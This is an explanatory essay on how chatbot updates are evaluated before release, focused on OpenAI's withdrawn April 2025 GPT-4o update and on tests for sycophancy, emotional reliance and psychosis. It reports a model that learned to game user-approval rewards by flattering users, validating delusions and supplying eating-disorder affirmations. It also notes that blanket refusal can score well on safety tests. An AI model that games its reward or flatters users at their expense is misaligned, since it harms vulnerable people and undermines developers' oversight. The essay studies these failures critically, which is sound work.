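# Deciding whether a consumer chatbot update is safe to release when its harms are psychological

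## How chatbot updates are released, and why psychological harm is hard to see beforehand

A consumer chatbot is a program that converses with the public in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Character.AI run others. Each chatbot depends on a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to produce plausible continuations. Users who have not picked a model get the default. When a company updates the default, all of these users start talking to the new version, whether or not they notice.

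An update can improve a chatbot's mathematics and also make it more likely to flatter users, encourage dependence or go along with a delusion. Before release, the company has to judge, largely on its own, whether the new model will do these things more than the old one. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Technological folie à deux* that general-purpose chatbots are not covered by the rules for medical software because companies do not market them as medical products. The group includes psychiatrists who have seen chatbot use associated with emerging psychosis and mania in their own UK clinics, as well as staff of Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI.

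### What an update changes

Developers build a chatbot's model in two phases. Pre-training teaches it to predict text, and post-training turns it into an assistant with a particular manner. Some updates introduce an entirely new model, while others keep the pre-trained model and redo the post-training, as OpenAI did in five major updates to GPT-4o within about a year. OpenAI described the process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which it published after withdrawing an overly flattering version of GPT-4o.

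In post-training, the model first learns to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The scores combine several reward signals, which may measure whether a response is correct, whether it is safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave), and whether users like it.

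How developers weight these signals affects how the model replies. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a flattering reply scores 0.9 for user approval and 0.5 for accuracy, while a candid reply scores 0.6 for approval and 0.9 for accuracy. If approval counts for 20% of the total and accuracy for 80%, the candid reply scores higher, at 0.84 to 0.58. If approval counts for 70% and accuracy for 30%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.78 to 0.69. Changing the weights was enough to favor flattery, although nobody told the model to flatter.

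Rewarding approval is risky because the people giving it are biased. Dohnány and colleagues list confirmation bias, the preference for information that supports what one already believes, and motivated reasoning, the habit of reasoning toward a comforting conclusion. A rater with these biases gives higher marks to a reply that agrees, and the model learns to agree. The thumbs-up is a proxy for the user's long-term interests, and training increases approval even where it differs from those interests.

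OpenAI's developers also try out many small adjustments separately before combining them in one candidate model. Any effect that depends on the combination therefore shows up only when the candidate is already going through the release checks.

### The order of checks

OpenAI has published the most detailed account of these checks, which describes its process as of May 2025. The company began with offline evaluations, which are tests run on stored or simulated conversations without real users. These covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Experienced model designers also talked to the candidate model to see how it felt to use, which they called a "vibe check".

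Safety evaluations formed a separate group. Some were launch-blocking, meaning a bad result could stop the release by itself. Others, such as tests for deception and hallucination (inventing facts), were mostly used to track progress. For the most capable models, OpenAI also checked whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and had people inside and outside the company attack it to find weaknesses. OpenAI reported the safety tests for big launches in a public system card.

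A candidate that passed went into an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new model to randomly chosen users and compared them with users of the old one. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. If the results were good, OpenAI began a staged rollout, giving the model to a growing share of users while staff watched for problems. It continued monitoring after everyone had the model.

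The company involves real users late in the release process, and then it learns mainly whether they like the model. Users may like a model very much even when it is flattering them into a bad decision.

### Side effects and misuse

Sycophancy and emotional reliance are two of the four kinds of harm at issue. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. OpenAI found that its withdrawn update not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Emotional reliance is attachment to a chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, obligations or well-being. Using a chatbot often or enjoying the conversation does not by itself qualify.

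A chatbot can also reinforce delusions or mania by treating a false belief as a discovery. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 reports from users and people who knew them. Delusions featured in 102 of the reports. Grandiose beliefs, such as having a special mission, appeared in 60, and persecutory beliefs in 40.

The remaining harm is a poor response to someone who is suicidal. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says ChatGPT should direct the person to professional help, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States or Samaritans in the United Kingdom. A reply can omit this or, worse, facilitate harm. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a survey of 202 people with mental-health concerns, counted a chatbot's behaviour as facilitating harm if it encouraged or normalised something harmful, discouraged the person from talking to others,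 or reinforced an ungrounded belief.

These side effects differ from misuse, where a user tries to get something harmful from the model, such as instructions for a weapon. A tester can check for misuse by sending the forbidden request and seeing whether the model refuses. With side effects, there is often no forbidden request to send. The user means no harm, the tendency comes from the company's own training, and each reply may seem kind. For example, "That could be an important idea" is harmless encouragement to most people, but it is dangerous to someone who has not slept for four days and believes he has broken the world's encryption.

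Companies designed their defences around misuse. In May 2025 OpenAI described the evaluations that could block a launch as "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user", though it also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. After release, the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models.

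### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that change and estimated, as percentages, how often such conversations occur in production traffic (the real conversations that users have with a released model). ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) gives the user base for those percentages as 800 million a week, the figure that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced earlier that month. The last column applies the same percentages to the 1.2 billion users of December 2026.

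| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week at 800 million users | People per week at 1.2 billion users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

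The last column is only an extrapolation. Since October 2025, OpenAI has replaced its default model and its number of users has grown by half, so the percentages may well have changed, though the company has not said whether they rose or fell. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, put weekly users at more than 900 million but gave no new rates.

One person may show several of these signs, so adding up the rows could count some people more than once. At 800 million users, between 1.2 million people (if the groups overlap as much as possible) and just under 3 million (if they do not overlap at all) show at least one sign in a given week. The total over a year must be higher, because some of these people change from week to week.

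These figures count signs in conversations, not people whom ChatGPT harmed. Someone who tells a chatbot about a suicide plan may have made the plan long before, and the chatbot may respond well. The counts can also miss people, since a manic user who calmly describes a breakthrough in physics may show no sign that a detector would recognise.

Detection errors can greatly distort estimates of rare conditions. If 0.07% of a million users, or 700 people, show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that is right 99% of the time about both affected and unaffected users would find 693 of them. It would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 999,300 users, or 9,993 people. Only about one flag in fifteen would be correct, and a company that simply counted flags would report a rate of 1.07% instead of 0.07%. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and says that small differences in method can change its figures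 considerably, but its announcement does not give the detector's error rate.

Estimates of how often people discuss mental health with chatbots depend on the definition used as much as on the classifier. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, ran a classifier over 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. When they required a real person explicitly seeking help for a psychological problem, 0.21% of conversations qualified. When they counted any mental health content, the share was 4.90%, or 23 times as many. Human reviewers judged about a third of the conversations the classifier flagged in a validation sample to be false alarms. The study is newer than OpenAI's and independent of it, but it can't be used to check OpenAI's rates because it counts conversations instead of people and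 covers far more than emergencies.

*Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* reports a figure from Anthropic that roughly 6% of Claude conversations in March and April 2026 involved personal guidance. Because this measures what people talk about, it is little help in estimating how many of them are unwell.

### Why tests before release miss the harm

The most obvious obstacle is rarity. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about one. A small A/B test would also include few such messages. OpenAI therefore fills its offline evaluations with conversations chosen as likely to draw out a bad response. This is a sensible way to compare two models on hard cases, but it does not show how often a model will fail in ordinary use. The failure rate on these tests is easy to mistake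 for the rate in ordinary use. In October 2025, the new default model met OpenAI's standard in 91% of its hard test conversations about suicide and self-harm. ABC7 Bay Area reported this as ChatGPT failing to direct people to help 9% of the time, although OpenAI had warned that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic.

Averages hide rare patterns of use. Teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% of them use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to OpenAI figures in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). If the danger lies mostly in very long sessions, an update could make those sessions much more harmful while barely changing the average time spent.

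The harm also takes time to develop. Allan Brooks, a ChatGPT user, spent nearly a month in 2025 believing that the fate of the world was in his hands. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, analysed more than a million words of his transcripts for *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) and found that ChatGPT fed the delusion throughout. Among the 185 reports of delusions and other harms, the median length of chatbot use was 12 months and the median duration of symptoms was 4 months. Only 64 reports gave the length of use, and it may include many months without problems, so we can't tell from it how quickly the harm began. Even so, ratings that users give seconds after a reply cannot capture harm that develops over weeks or months, and an A/B test that lasts a few days will miss most of it.

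Conversation length matters as well as elapsed time, because a model's reply depends on everything earlier in the conversation. Dohnány and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which the user voices a suspicion, the chatbot validates it, and the user returns with a firmer version, which shapes the next reply. They simulated this with two copies of GPT-4o-mini, one playing a user with some degree of paranoia and the other a chatbot. Across 300 conversations of ten turns each, paranoia on either side increased it on the other. This is at most weak evidence about people, because no human took part and the researchers assigned the chatbot its persona, which was sometimes paranoid. It does show why a test that grades one reply to one message can pass a model that would do badly by the fortieth reply.

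Real logs contain conversations far longer than that. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) studied 19 users who had exchanged about 391,000 messages with chatbots in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages but the mean is about 82, so a minority of very long conversations must account for much of the total. Trouble can also build up across separate conversations that each look harmless alone, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026).

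The risk of psychological harm depends on the user. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reported that 61% of the cases that researchers classed as "AI psychosis" at one large medical centre involved people in their first episode of psychosis. Such people may have no diagnosis when they start using the chatbot, so a company could not screen them out by asking users about their medical history. Dohnány and colleagues suggest several reasons why some users are more exposed: people with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, socially anxious people may prefer a companion that never rejects them, and isolated people have fewer friends to tell them that an idea is strange. A model could therefore seriously harm people in these groups while leaving the average user unaffected or even better off.

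Finally, many of the people who come to harm would have fallen ill anyway, and some people may turn to chatbots because they are already unwell. In the survey of 202 people with mental-health concerns, about half reported suicidal thoughts in the past year. The researchers adjusted for distress, active suicidal thoughts, self-harm and inpatient care when they looked for links between a chatbot's behaviour and how its users fared. This helps, but a survey at one point in time cannot establish whether the chatbot's behaviour or the users' problems came first.

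Counting cases across a whole population runs into the same difficulty. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 people in 10,000 develop a first psychosis each year. Among 800 million users, that would be 160,000 cases a year, or about 3,000 a week, even without chatbots. An update that raised the rate by 5% would add about 150 cases a week, scattered across clinics worldwide. Dohnány and colleagues say the standard assessments used in clinics still need questions about chatbot use.

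## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users too much. The company published a postmortem on May 2. Reporters for The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously, for an article that Khaleej Times reprinted in November. The two accounts agree on most of the facts but differ on how clearly OpenAI's testers had warned about sycophancy before the launch.

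### How the training changes combined

GPT-4o already owed much of its popularity to training on what users liked. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in ziyunli's notes on *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, reported that ChatGPT asked users to choose between two replies millions of times a day, and that engineers trained the model on their choices. Prerelease versions trained heavily this way improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning, but users liked the result so much that the engineers kept relying on the method in later updates. Some employees had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

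For the April update, engineers built many versions with slightly different training recipes. According to OpenAI, the changes included better use of user feedback, fresher data and improvements to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. Each change looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy.

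Changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the existing rewards score a candid reply 0.30 points above a flattering one, and that each of three changes shifts the balance towards flattery by 0.12. The candid reply still scores higher by 0.18 with any one change and by 0.06 with any two. With all three, the flattering reply scores higher by 0.06, and training pushes the model towards it. A developer who tested each change separately would have found that all three models still favoured candour.

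Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suggests that the thumbs data had so much influence because OpenAI trained a separate model to predict users' ratings, and the chatbot learned too easily to score well on it. He argues that reinforcement learning with several rewards optimizes for the simplest. This fits the events, since pleasing someone is easier than solving their problem, but it is an outsider's reconstruction. OpenAI called its own explanation an early assessment and did not quantify each change's contribution. It was even less sure about memory, which had worsened sycophancy in some cases, though there was no evidence of a broad effect. The Times reported that the teams that examined the update afterwards found, more simply, that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

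Meta was using similar feedback at the time. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward that Meta trained on "Love" reactions, which users of the Meta AI chatbot can give by pressing and holding on a reply. Each training example contains up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the reply, and a label for whether the user gave it a Love reaction. Meta combined this reward with two others, one for helpfulness, based on expert annotators' preferences, and one for safety. A Love reaction is as immediate as a thumbs-up and has the same weakness.

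### What each check found

OpenAI's engineers narrowed the candidates for the April update to the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety, then gave those to some users in A/B tests. One version, which staff called HH, stood out.

| Check | Result for HH | Why it did not stop the launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline evaluations | Generally good, including the tests of behaviour | They were not broad or deep enough to detect sycophancy |
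| Safety evaluations | Among the best of the candidates | The tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious use |
| A/B test | Users preferred HH and were more likely to return daily | The measures could not separate flattery from usefulness |
| Expert testers | Some said that the model felt slightly off | Their opinion could not block a launch |
| Sycophancy evaluation | None | OpenAI had no such test in its release process |

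The finding about daily return comes from four employees who spoke to the Times, and neither they nor OpenAI gave its size. It is also hard to interpret, since people may return to a chatbot because it is useful or because it tells them they are brilliant. OpenAI already had a reason to be wary of the measure. In late 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. The study does not prove that heavy use harmed them, since troubled people may use chatbots more, but it does mean that more use is poor evidence of benefit.

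Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected to HH. A member told the Times that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. According to the Times, the team ran its "vibe check" after the A/B test, so it was objecting to a version that users had already favoured.

Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. Both accounts could be accurate if the testers used the word among themselves but left it out of their formal feedback. But if the decision-makers had read the channel, they overrode a specific concern about sycophancy rather than a vague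 unease. Investigators for 42 states have since demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user engagement, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, and those records might show how specific the warning was.

Either way, the risk was not new to the company. OpenAI had instructed GPT-4o not to be sycophantic in its Model Spec, writing in a passage quoted by Fortune that "the assistant exists to help the user, not flatter them". Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of Reddit posts that includes a timeline of what was public about GPT-4o's emotional pull, dates OpenAI's awareness of emotional reliance as a potential concern to August 2024 at the latest. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance and on mirroring, a chatbot's habit of copying its user, but had not yet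 made their work part of the release process. In March 2025, a month before HH, Altman and other leaders also received a series of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

### Why OpenAI launched it anyway

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update that had done well in evaluations and A/B tests "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". OpenAI launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

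The release rules made that outcome likely. *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* (2025) points out that tests for catastrophic risks could block a launch, but concerns about personality could not. A bad safety score would have stopped HH unless someone argued for an exception. When testers had a bad impression, anyone who wanted to stop the launch had to make the case for stopping it.

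Lambert also points to the habits of the profession. He estimates that a company looks at something like hundreds of signals before a release, and researchers make their careers by raising measurable scores. Models that feel odd are also common, and it can be hard to say what is wrong with them. When many scores are good and a few colleagues are uneasy, decision-makers will tend to trust the scores. OpenAI also expected users to find the update fairly subtle, which would not have encouraged anyone to delay it.

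The role of commercial pressure is harder to judge. Lambert rejects the theory that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose, and says that people who train model behaviour at several companies told him they did not consider user retention at all. The Times found that by April 2025 the rate of daily or weekly return had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. Both claims can be true, because if the people choosing between the trainers' candidate models counted retention in HH's favour, their choice would favour a clingy model even if nobody had set out to build one.

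### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Altman announced that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". In the release notes, OpenAI described better memory and problem-solving, along with "subtle changes to the way it responds" meant to make the model more proactive. Neowin (2025) reported that the company published no new benchmark results and offered the update only in ChatGPT, not through the API (the interface that outside programs use to access a model). Outside researchers therefore could not run their automated tests on it in the usual way.

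Over the weekend, OpenAI's staff monitored early use while users posted examples online. One person asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Other replies were dangerous. A user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

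By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. This was a quick way to reduce the flattery while HH remained in service, because editing the prompt doesn't require retraining the model. On Monday OpenAI began the full rollback, which took about 24 hours because staff wanted to keep the service stable. Altman wrote on Tuesday afternoon that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped it would be complete for paying users later that day.

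HH was in general use for about three and a half days, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI monitored user feedback and internal signals, but it has not said which internal signals, if any, revealed the problem independently of the complaints. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in June 2025 the company rolled back a version of another model, o4-mini, after automated tools detected a rise in content flags, but such tools would not flag praise for a bad business plan because it contains no forbidden content.

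The rollback also restored a model that was sycophantic, though less so. OpenAI returned users to the late March version, known internally as GG, and described it as more balanced. But Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the Times reported that GG was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

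GG might have looked safe only because HH was worse. If a company compares each candidate only with the model it replaces, sycophancy can grow a little with every update, and after a scandal, going back to the previous version looks like a return to normal. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. It did not sort the cases by model version, so we can't tell from them how much harm GG did, but they make it implausible that the danger was confined to the three and a half days of HH. OpenAI kept GPT-4o as the default until August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced it, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

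### What OpenAI promised to change

In its postmortem, OpenAI committed itself to the following:

- Treat problems of behaviour, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, as launch-blocking, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good.
- Add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, and improve offline evaluations and A/B tests more generally.
- Give more weight to spot checks and hands-on testing.
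- In some cases, let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch.
- Test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec.
- Announce even subtle updates, with an explanation of their known limitations.

In its first statement, a few days earlier, the company had also said it would revise its use of feedback to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight, and would let users choose among several default personalities.

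OpenAI's most important promise was to let qualitative evidence block a launch, because this addressed the reason it had overruled its testers. Later launches have tested the promise, but OpenAI did not say when making it who would judge that evidence, how bad a result would have to be to stop a launch, or whether it would tell the public when a concern had stopped one.

Some of the other measures have limits. People who volunteer for an alpha phase are likely to be enthusiasts, and a tester in the early stages of mania may rate the model highly. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than an immediate thumbs-up, but a person can be satisfied for months with a chatbot that is isolating them. OpenAI also did not promise to stop counting return visits in a model's favour. Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, later told the Times that OpenAI still tracks return visits, which it treats as evidence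 that people find ChatGPT useful.

### Whether another check would have stopped the launch

According to the Times, the company's main conclusion was that it urgently needed tests for sycophancy. Such a test would probably have detected the change in HH, since users exposed it within two days with simple prompts and OpenAI described the model as noticeably more sycophantic than before. Testers could also have weighed a sycophancy score against the A/B results.

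The value of a sycophancy test depends largely on what it measures. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, believes the company should certainly have had one, but in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* he also asks what it would have shown. Many tests check whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. Cheng (2025) argues that these miss social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. For example, if a user says "I think I did something wrong" and the model assures them that they did not, it flatters the user by contradicting them, and a test that counts agreement would score the reply as independent. Most personal questions also have no answer key, so a single reply is hard to grade.

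An average can also hide the problem. According to figures quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Suppose conversations about spirituality made up 5% of a test, and an update doubled their rate of sycophancy from 19% to 38% without changing the rate in other conversations. The overall rate would rise by less than one percentage point. A company could dismiss that as noise, although the chatbot had become much worse for people asking spiritual questions, such as whether God had chosen them.

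Even a clear result on a sycophancy test would have stopped the update only if OpenAI had treated it as grounds to block a release, which it mostly did not do with its tests for hallucination and deception. Despite intense public criticism, OpenAI kept GG, which it knew was sycophantic, because it judged that the gains in coding and mathematics outweighed the problem. Before the scandal, when HH was scoring well on nearly everything, OpenAI might well have likewise released it despite a poor sycophancy score. The test would have stopped HH if OpenAI had set a limit in advance and kept to it.

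A longer A/B test with the same measures looks less promising. Over a month, users might have tired of the flattery, as OpenAI hinted when it admitted to neglecting how people's interactions change over time. But HH was already making users more likely to return each day, and those who were becoming attached to it would have raised that rate further. The extra weeks would have helped only if OpenAI had also measured something else, such as loneliness, dependence or time spent with other people.

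The 981-person study with MIT shows that the company could run a month-long trial of this kind. Doing so for every major update would have been a serious burden, since five four-week trials would take up 20 weeks of a year. A trial of that size could detect that the average participant was becoming lonelier, but it would have been far too small to detect the rarest harms, such as the model reinforcing delusions. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a group of 981 people would include, on average, fewer than one such person in a given week.

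A slower rollout would have helped more than a longer trial with the old measures. OpenAI went from a small test to everyone in about a day, and the complaints took about two days to become unmistakable. If it had paused for a week at 10% of its users, about 50 million people would still have tried the update, surely enough to produce the same jokes and screenshots. The pause would not have prevented the launch, but it would have spared most users the update.

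Giving the expert testers a veto is the only change that could have worked with the evidence OpenAI already had. They might not have used it, since only some of them objected and OpenAI describes their concern in mild terms. Their judgment also had limits. The Times credits the same team with helping to turn ChatGPT from a prudent robot into a warm, empathetic friend, and there is no report that the team tried to stop GG. A team that has spent years making a chatbot warmer may notice a sudden jump in flattery more readily than a gradual rise.

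If many good models feel odd at first, as Lambert suggests, testers with an absolute veto would also block some that are harmless or even better than their predecessors. Nobody has published how often OpenAI's testers object to a model that later turns out to be fine, so it is impossible to estimate how often a veto would block a good one.

In April 2025, a more limited power would have been enough, such as the right for testers to hold HH until someone had checked their specific complaint. One way to check it would have been to give HH and several older versions a few hundred bad business plans, rash decisions and grandiose ideas, and compare the replies. That might have taken a few days. Including versions older than GG would have mattered, because if OpenAI had compared HH only with GG, it could have toned HH down just until it was as sycophantic as GG.

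## Testing a candidate model before users see it

A company cannot test for emotional reliance until it has decided what counts as a bad reply. This is hard because unhealthy attachment is a pattern in someone's life, and a tester sees only a conversation. The company therefore has to write down which messages suggest unhealthy attachment and how the model should answer them.

### Defining a bad reply

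OpenAI has written guides, which it calls taxonomies, to different kinds of sensitive conversation. Each guide describes the properties of one kind, along with ideal and undesired replies. One covers emotional reliance, and another covers psychosis and mania, as well as less severe signs such as an isolated delusion. OpenAI asked outside mental health experts to review its definitions.

In one of OpenAI's published examples, a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. In the approved reply, ChatGPT thanks the user, says it is there to add to what people give them rather than replace it, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier. A reply such as "I understand you better than they do" would fail because it encourages the user to prefer the chatbot. A grader can tell these replies apart without knowing anything else about the user, but would give the same grade whether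 the user was joking or had not left home for a month.

Clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI often disagreed. They reached the same verdict, desirable or undesirable, in 71% to 77% of cases, but two people tossing coins would agree half the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is the actual agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest possible improvement on chance. If chance agreement was 50%, OpenAI's range corresponds to a kappa between 0.42 and 0.54, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

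If each clinician approved of 80% of the replies, two clinicians would agree 68% of the time by chance, and the kappa would fall to between 0.09 and 0.28. OpenAI describes the reliability as "fair" but does not give the kappa or the share of replies that clinicians approved. For comparison, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, reports that an automated grader matched the majority of its experts in 83.3% of cases, a kappa of 0.667.

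How to interpret the disagreement depends on its cause. If there is a right answer and clinicians sometimes miss it, their ratings can still be used to compare models, but they understate improvements. For instance, two clinicians who are each right 85% of the time, and err independently, will agree in about 75% of cases. If a new model cuts the true share of bad replies from 40% to 10%, these clinicians will report a fall from 43% to 22%, so a reduction of three quarters will look like one of about half.

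Clinicians may also disagree because their profession has no settled view, for example on how firmly to contradict a frightened person's delusion. More raters would not solve that, so the company has to pick a standard. A high score then means that the model follows the company's standard, which many competent clinicians might reject.

### Fixed sets of hard prompts

In the simplest offline evaluation, the candidate model writes the next reply in each of a set of stored conversations. Another language model usually grades the replies, so the test is easy to repeat for every candidate.

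OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports two tests that were new in October 2025, one for emotional reliance and one for mental health (delusions, psychosis and mania). Each contains more than 1,000 conversations. The score, called not_unsafe, is the share of replies that contain nothing OpenAI's policy disallows. A model that breaks the policy in 24 of 1,000 replies scores 0.976.

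OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. In the system card for GPT-5.1, a later model, OpenAI says its offline evaluations are close to a "worst case". They are typically very long conversations with bad replies from older models inserted. For example, the candidate might take over after an earlier model has agreed that the user's neighbours are spying on him. This tests whether the candidate can recover from an earlier model's mistake, but not whether it would have made the mistake itself.

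The October results compared two versions of ChatGPT's default model, released seven weeks apart. The score for emotional reliance improved from 0.507 to 0.976, and the score for mental health from 0.273 to 0.926. Scores on OpenAI's older self-harm tests improved less, from 0.874 to 0.933 where users expressed an intention to harm themselves and from 0.805 to 0.890 where they sought instructions. The emotional reliance and mental health tests did not exist when OpenAI released the August version, so it ran them on that model afterwards. By then, hundreds of millions of people had been using a default model that failed nearly three quarters of the hard mental health cases.

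The way OpenAI chose the cases probably exaggerates the improvement. Suppose an old model and a new one are equally good, and each fails on a random 10% of prompts. On a test built from the old model's failures, the old model will score 0% and the new one about 90%. OpenAI's selection was less extreme, and the company has other evidence of a real improvement, but some of the rise may come from this effect.

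The not_unsafe score also doesn't measure flattery, which breaks no content policy, so a model as flattering as HH, the withdrawn GPT-4o update, could score well. Neither the October addendum nor OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (March 2026) has a section on sycophancy, although OpenAI may test for it without reporting the results there. The score may also miss a failure to refer someone to help, depending on how the company words its policy. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reports research which found that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to make such referrals.

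A model can also do well on not_unsafe by refusing to talk. Anthropic guards against this in its tests on suicide and self-harm by using three groups of messages:

- Clearly dangerous requests, such as a person in crisis asking for methods of self-harm.
- Harmless requests, such as questions about research on suicide prevention.
- Ambiguous ones, such as fiction or an indirect expression of distress.

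The test includes both dangerous and harmless messages, so a model that refuses everything will pass on the dangerous ones but fail on the harmless ones. However, each message is sent without any earlier conversation, so the test cannot show whether the model would give in after an hour of pleading.

Anthropic reports these results in its system cards. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 treats user well-being as its own category of evaluation, and the contents page of another card lists separate tests for suicide and self-harm and for disordered eating. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5's well-being results were comparable to those of Opus 4.8, but that its replies were longer and more detailed than desirable in some harm-reduction contexts (where the aim is to make a risky behaviour less dangerous). A pass rate alone would not have shown this, because an acceptable reply can still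 be too long or too detailed.

Other tests grade how helpful a reply is as well as whether it is safe. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the 610 conversations about mental health from the 5,000 in HealthBench, OpenAI's general medical test. Clinicians checked the selection, and physicians had already written criteria for a good answer to each conversation. The leading models were statistically tied, and two of the 20 tested showed measurable refusal behaviour. The test may therefore not help a company choose between a candidate and the model it would replace, because both are likely to be among the tied models.

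OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a test that more than 80 licensed experts helped develop. OpenAI says most earlier evaluations focused on emergencies and used broad criteria, which left out everyday stress, difficult relationships and people supporting someone else. An automatically generated news brief, DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), reports that the test has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages and 5,262 weighted criteria, or about four per conversation.

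With weighted criteria, a reply earns points for what it does well, but its strengths can make up for its failures. For example, a test might give 5 points for asking whether the user is safe, 3 for suggesting a crisis line and 2 for a warm tone. A warm reply that asks about safety but never mentions a crisis line would get 7 out of 10. A mediocre reply to an ordinary question could get the same score, so a company that wants to block a launch over missing crisis lines has to check that criterion separately.

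### Dynamic evaluations

In a dynamic evaluation, a second language model plays the user, so its messages can respond to the candidate's replies in a way that fixed prompts can't. The testers give this simulated user a personality, a problem and instructions on how to behave, and they choose how many turns the conversation lasts. If the candidate gently challenges a delusion in its second reply, the rest of the conversation may be quite different than if it had agreed. A third model then grades the transcript.

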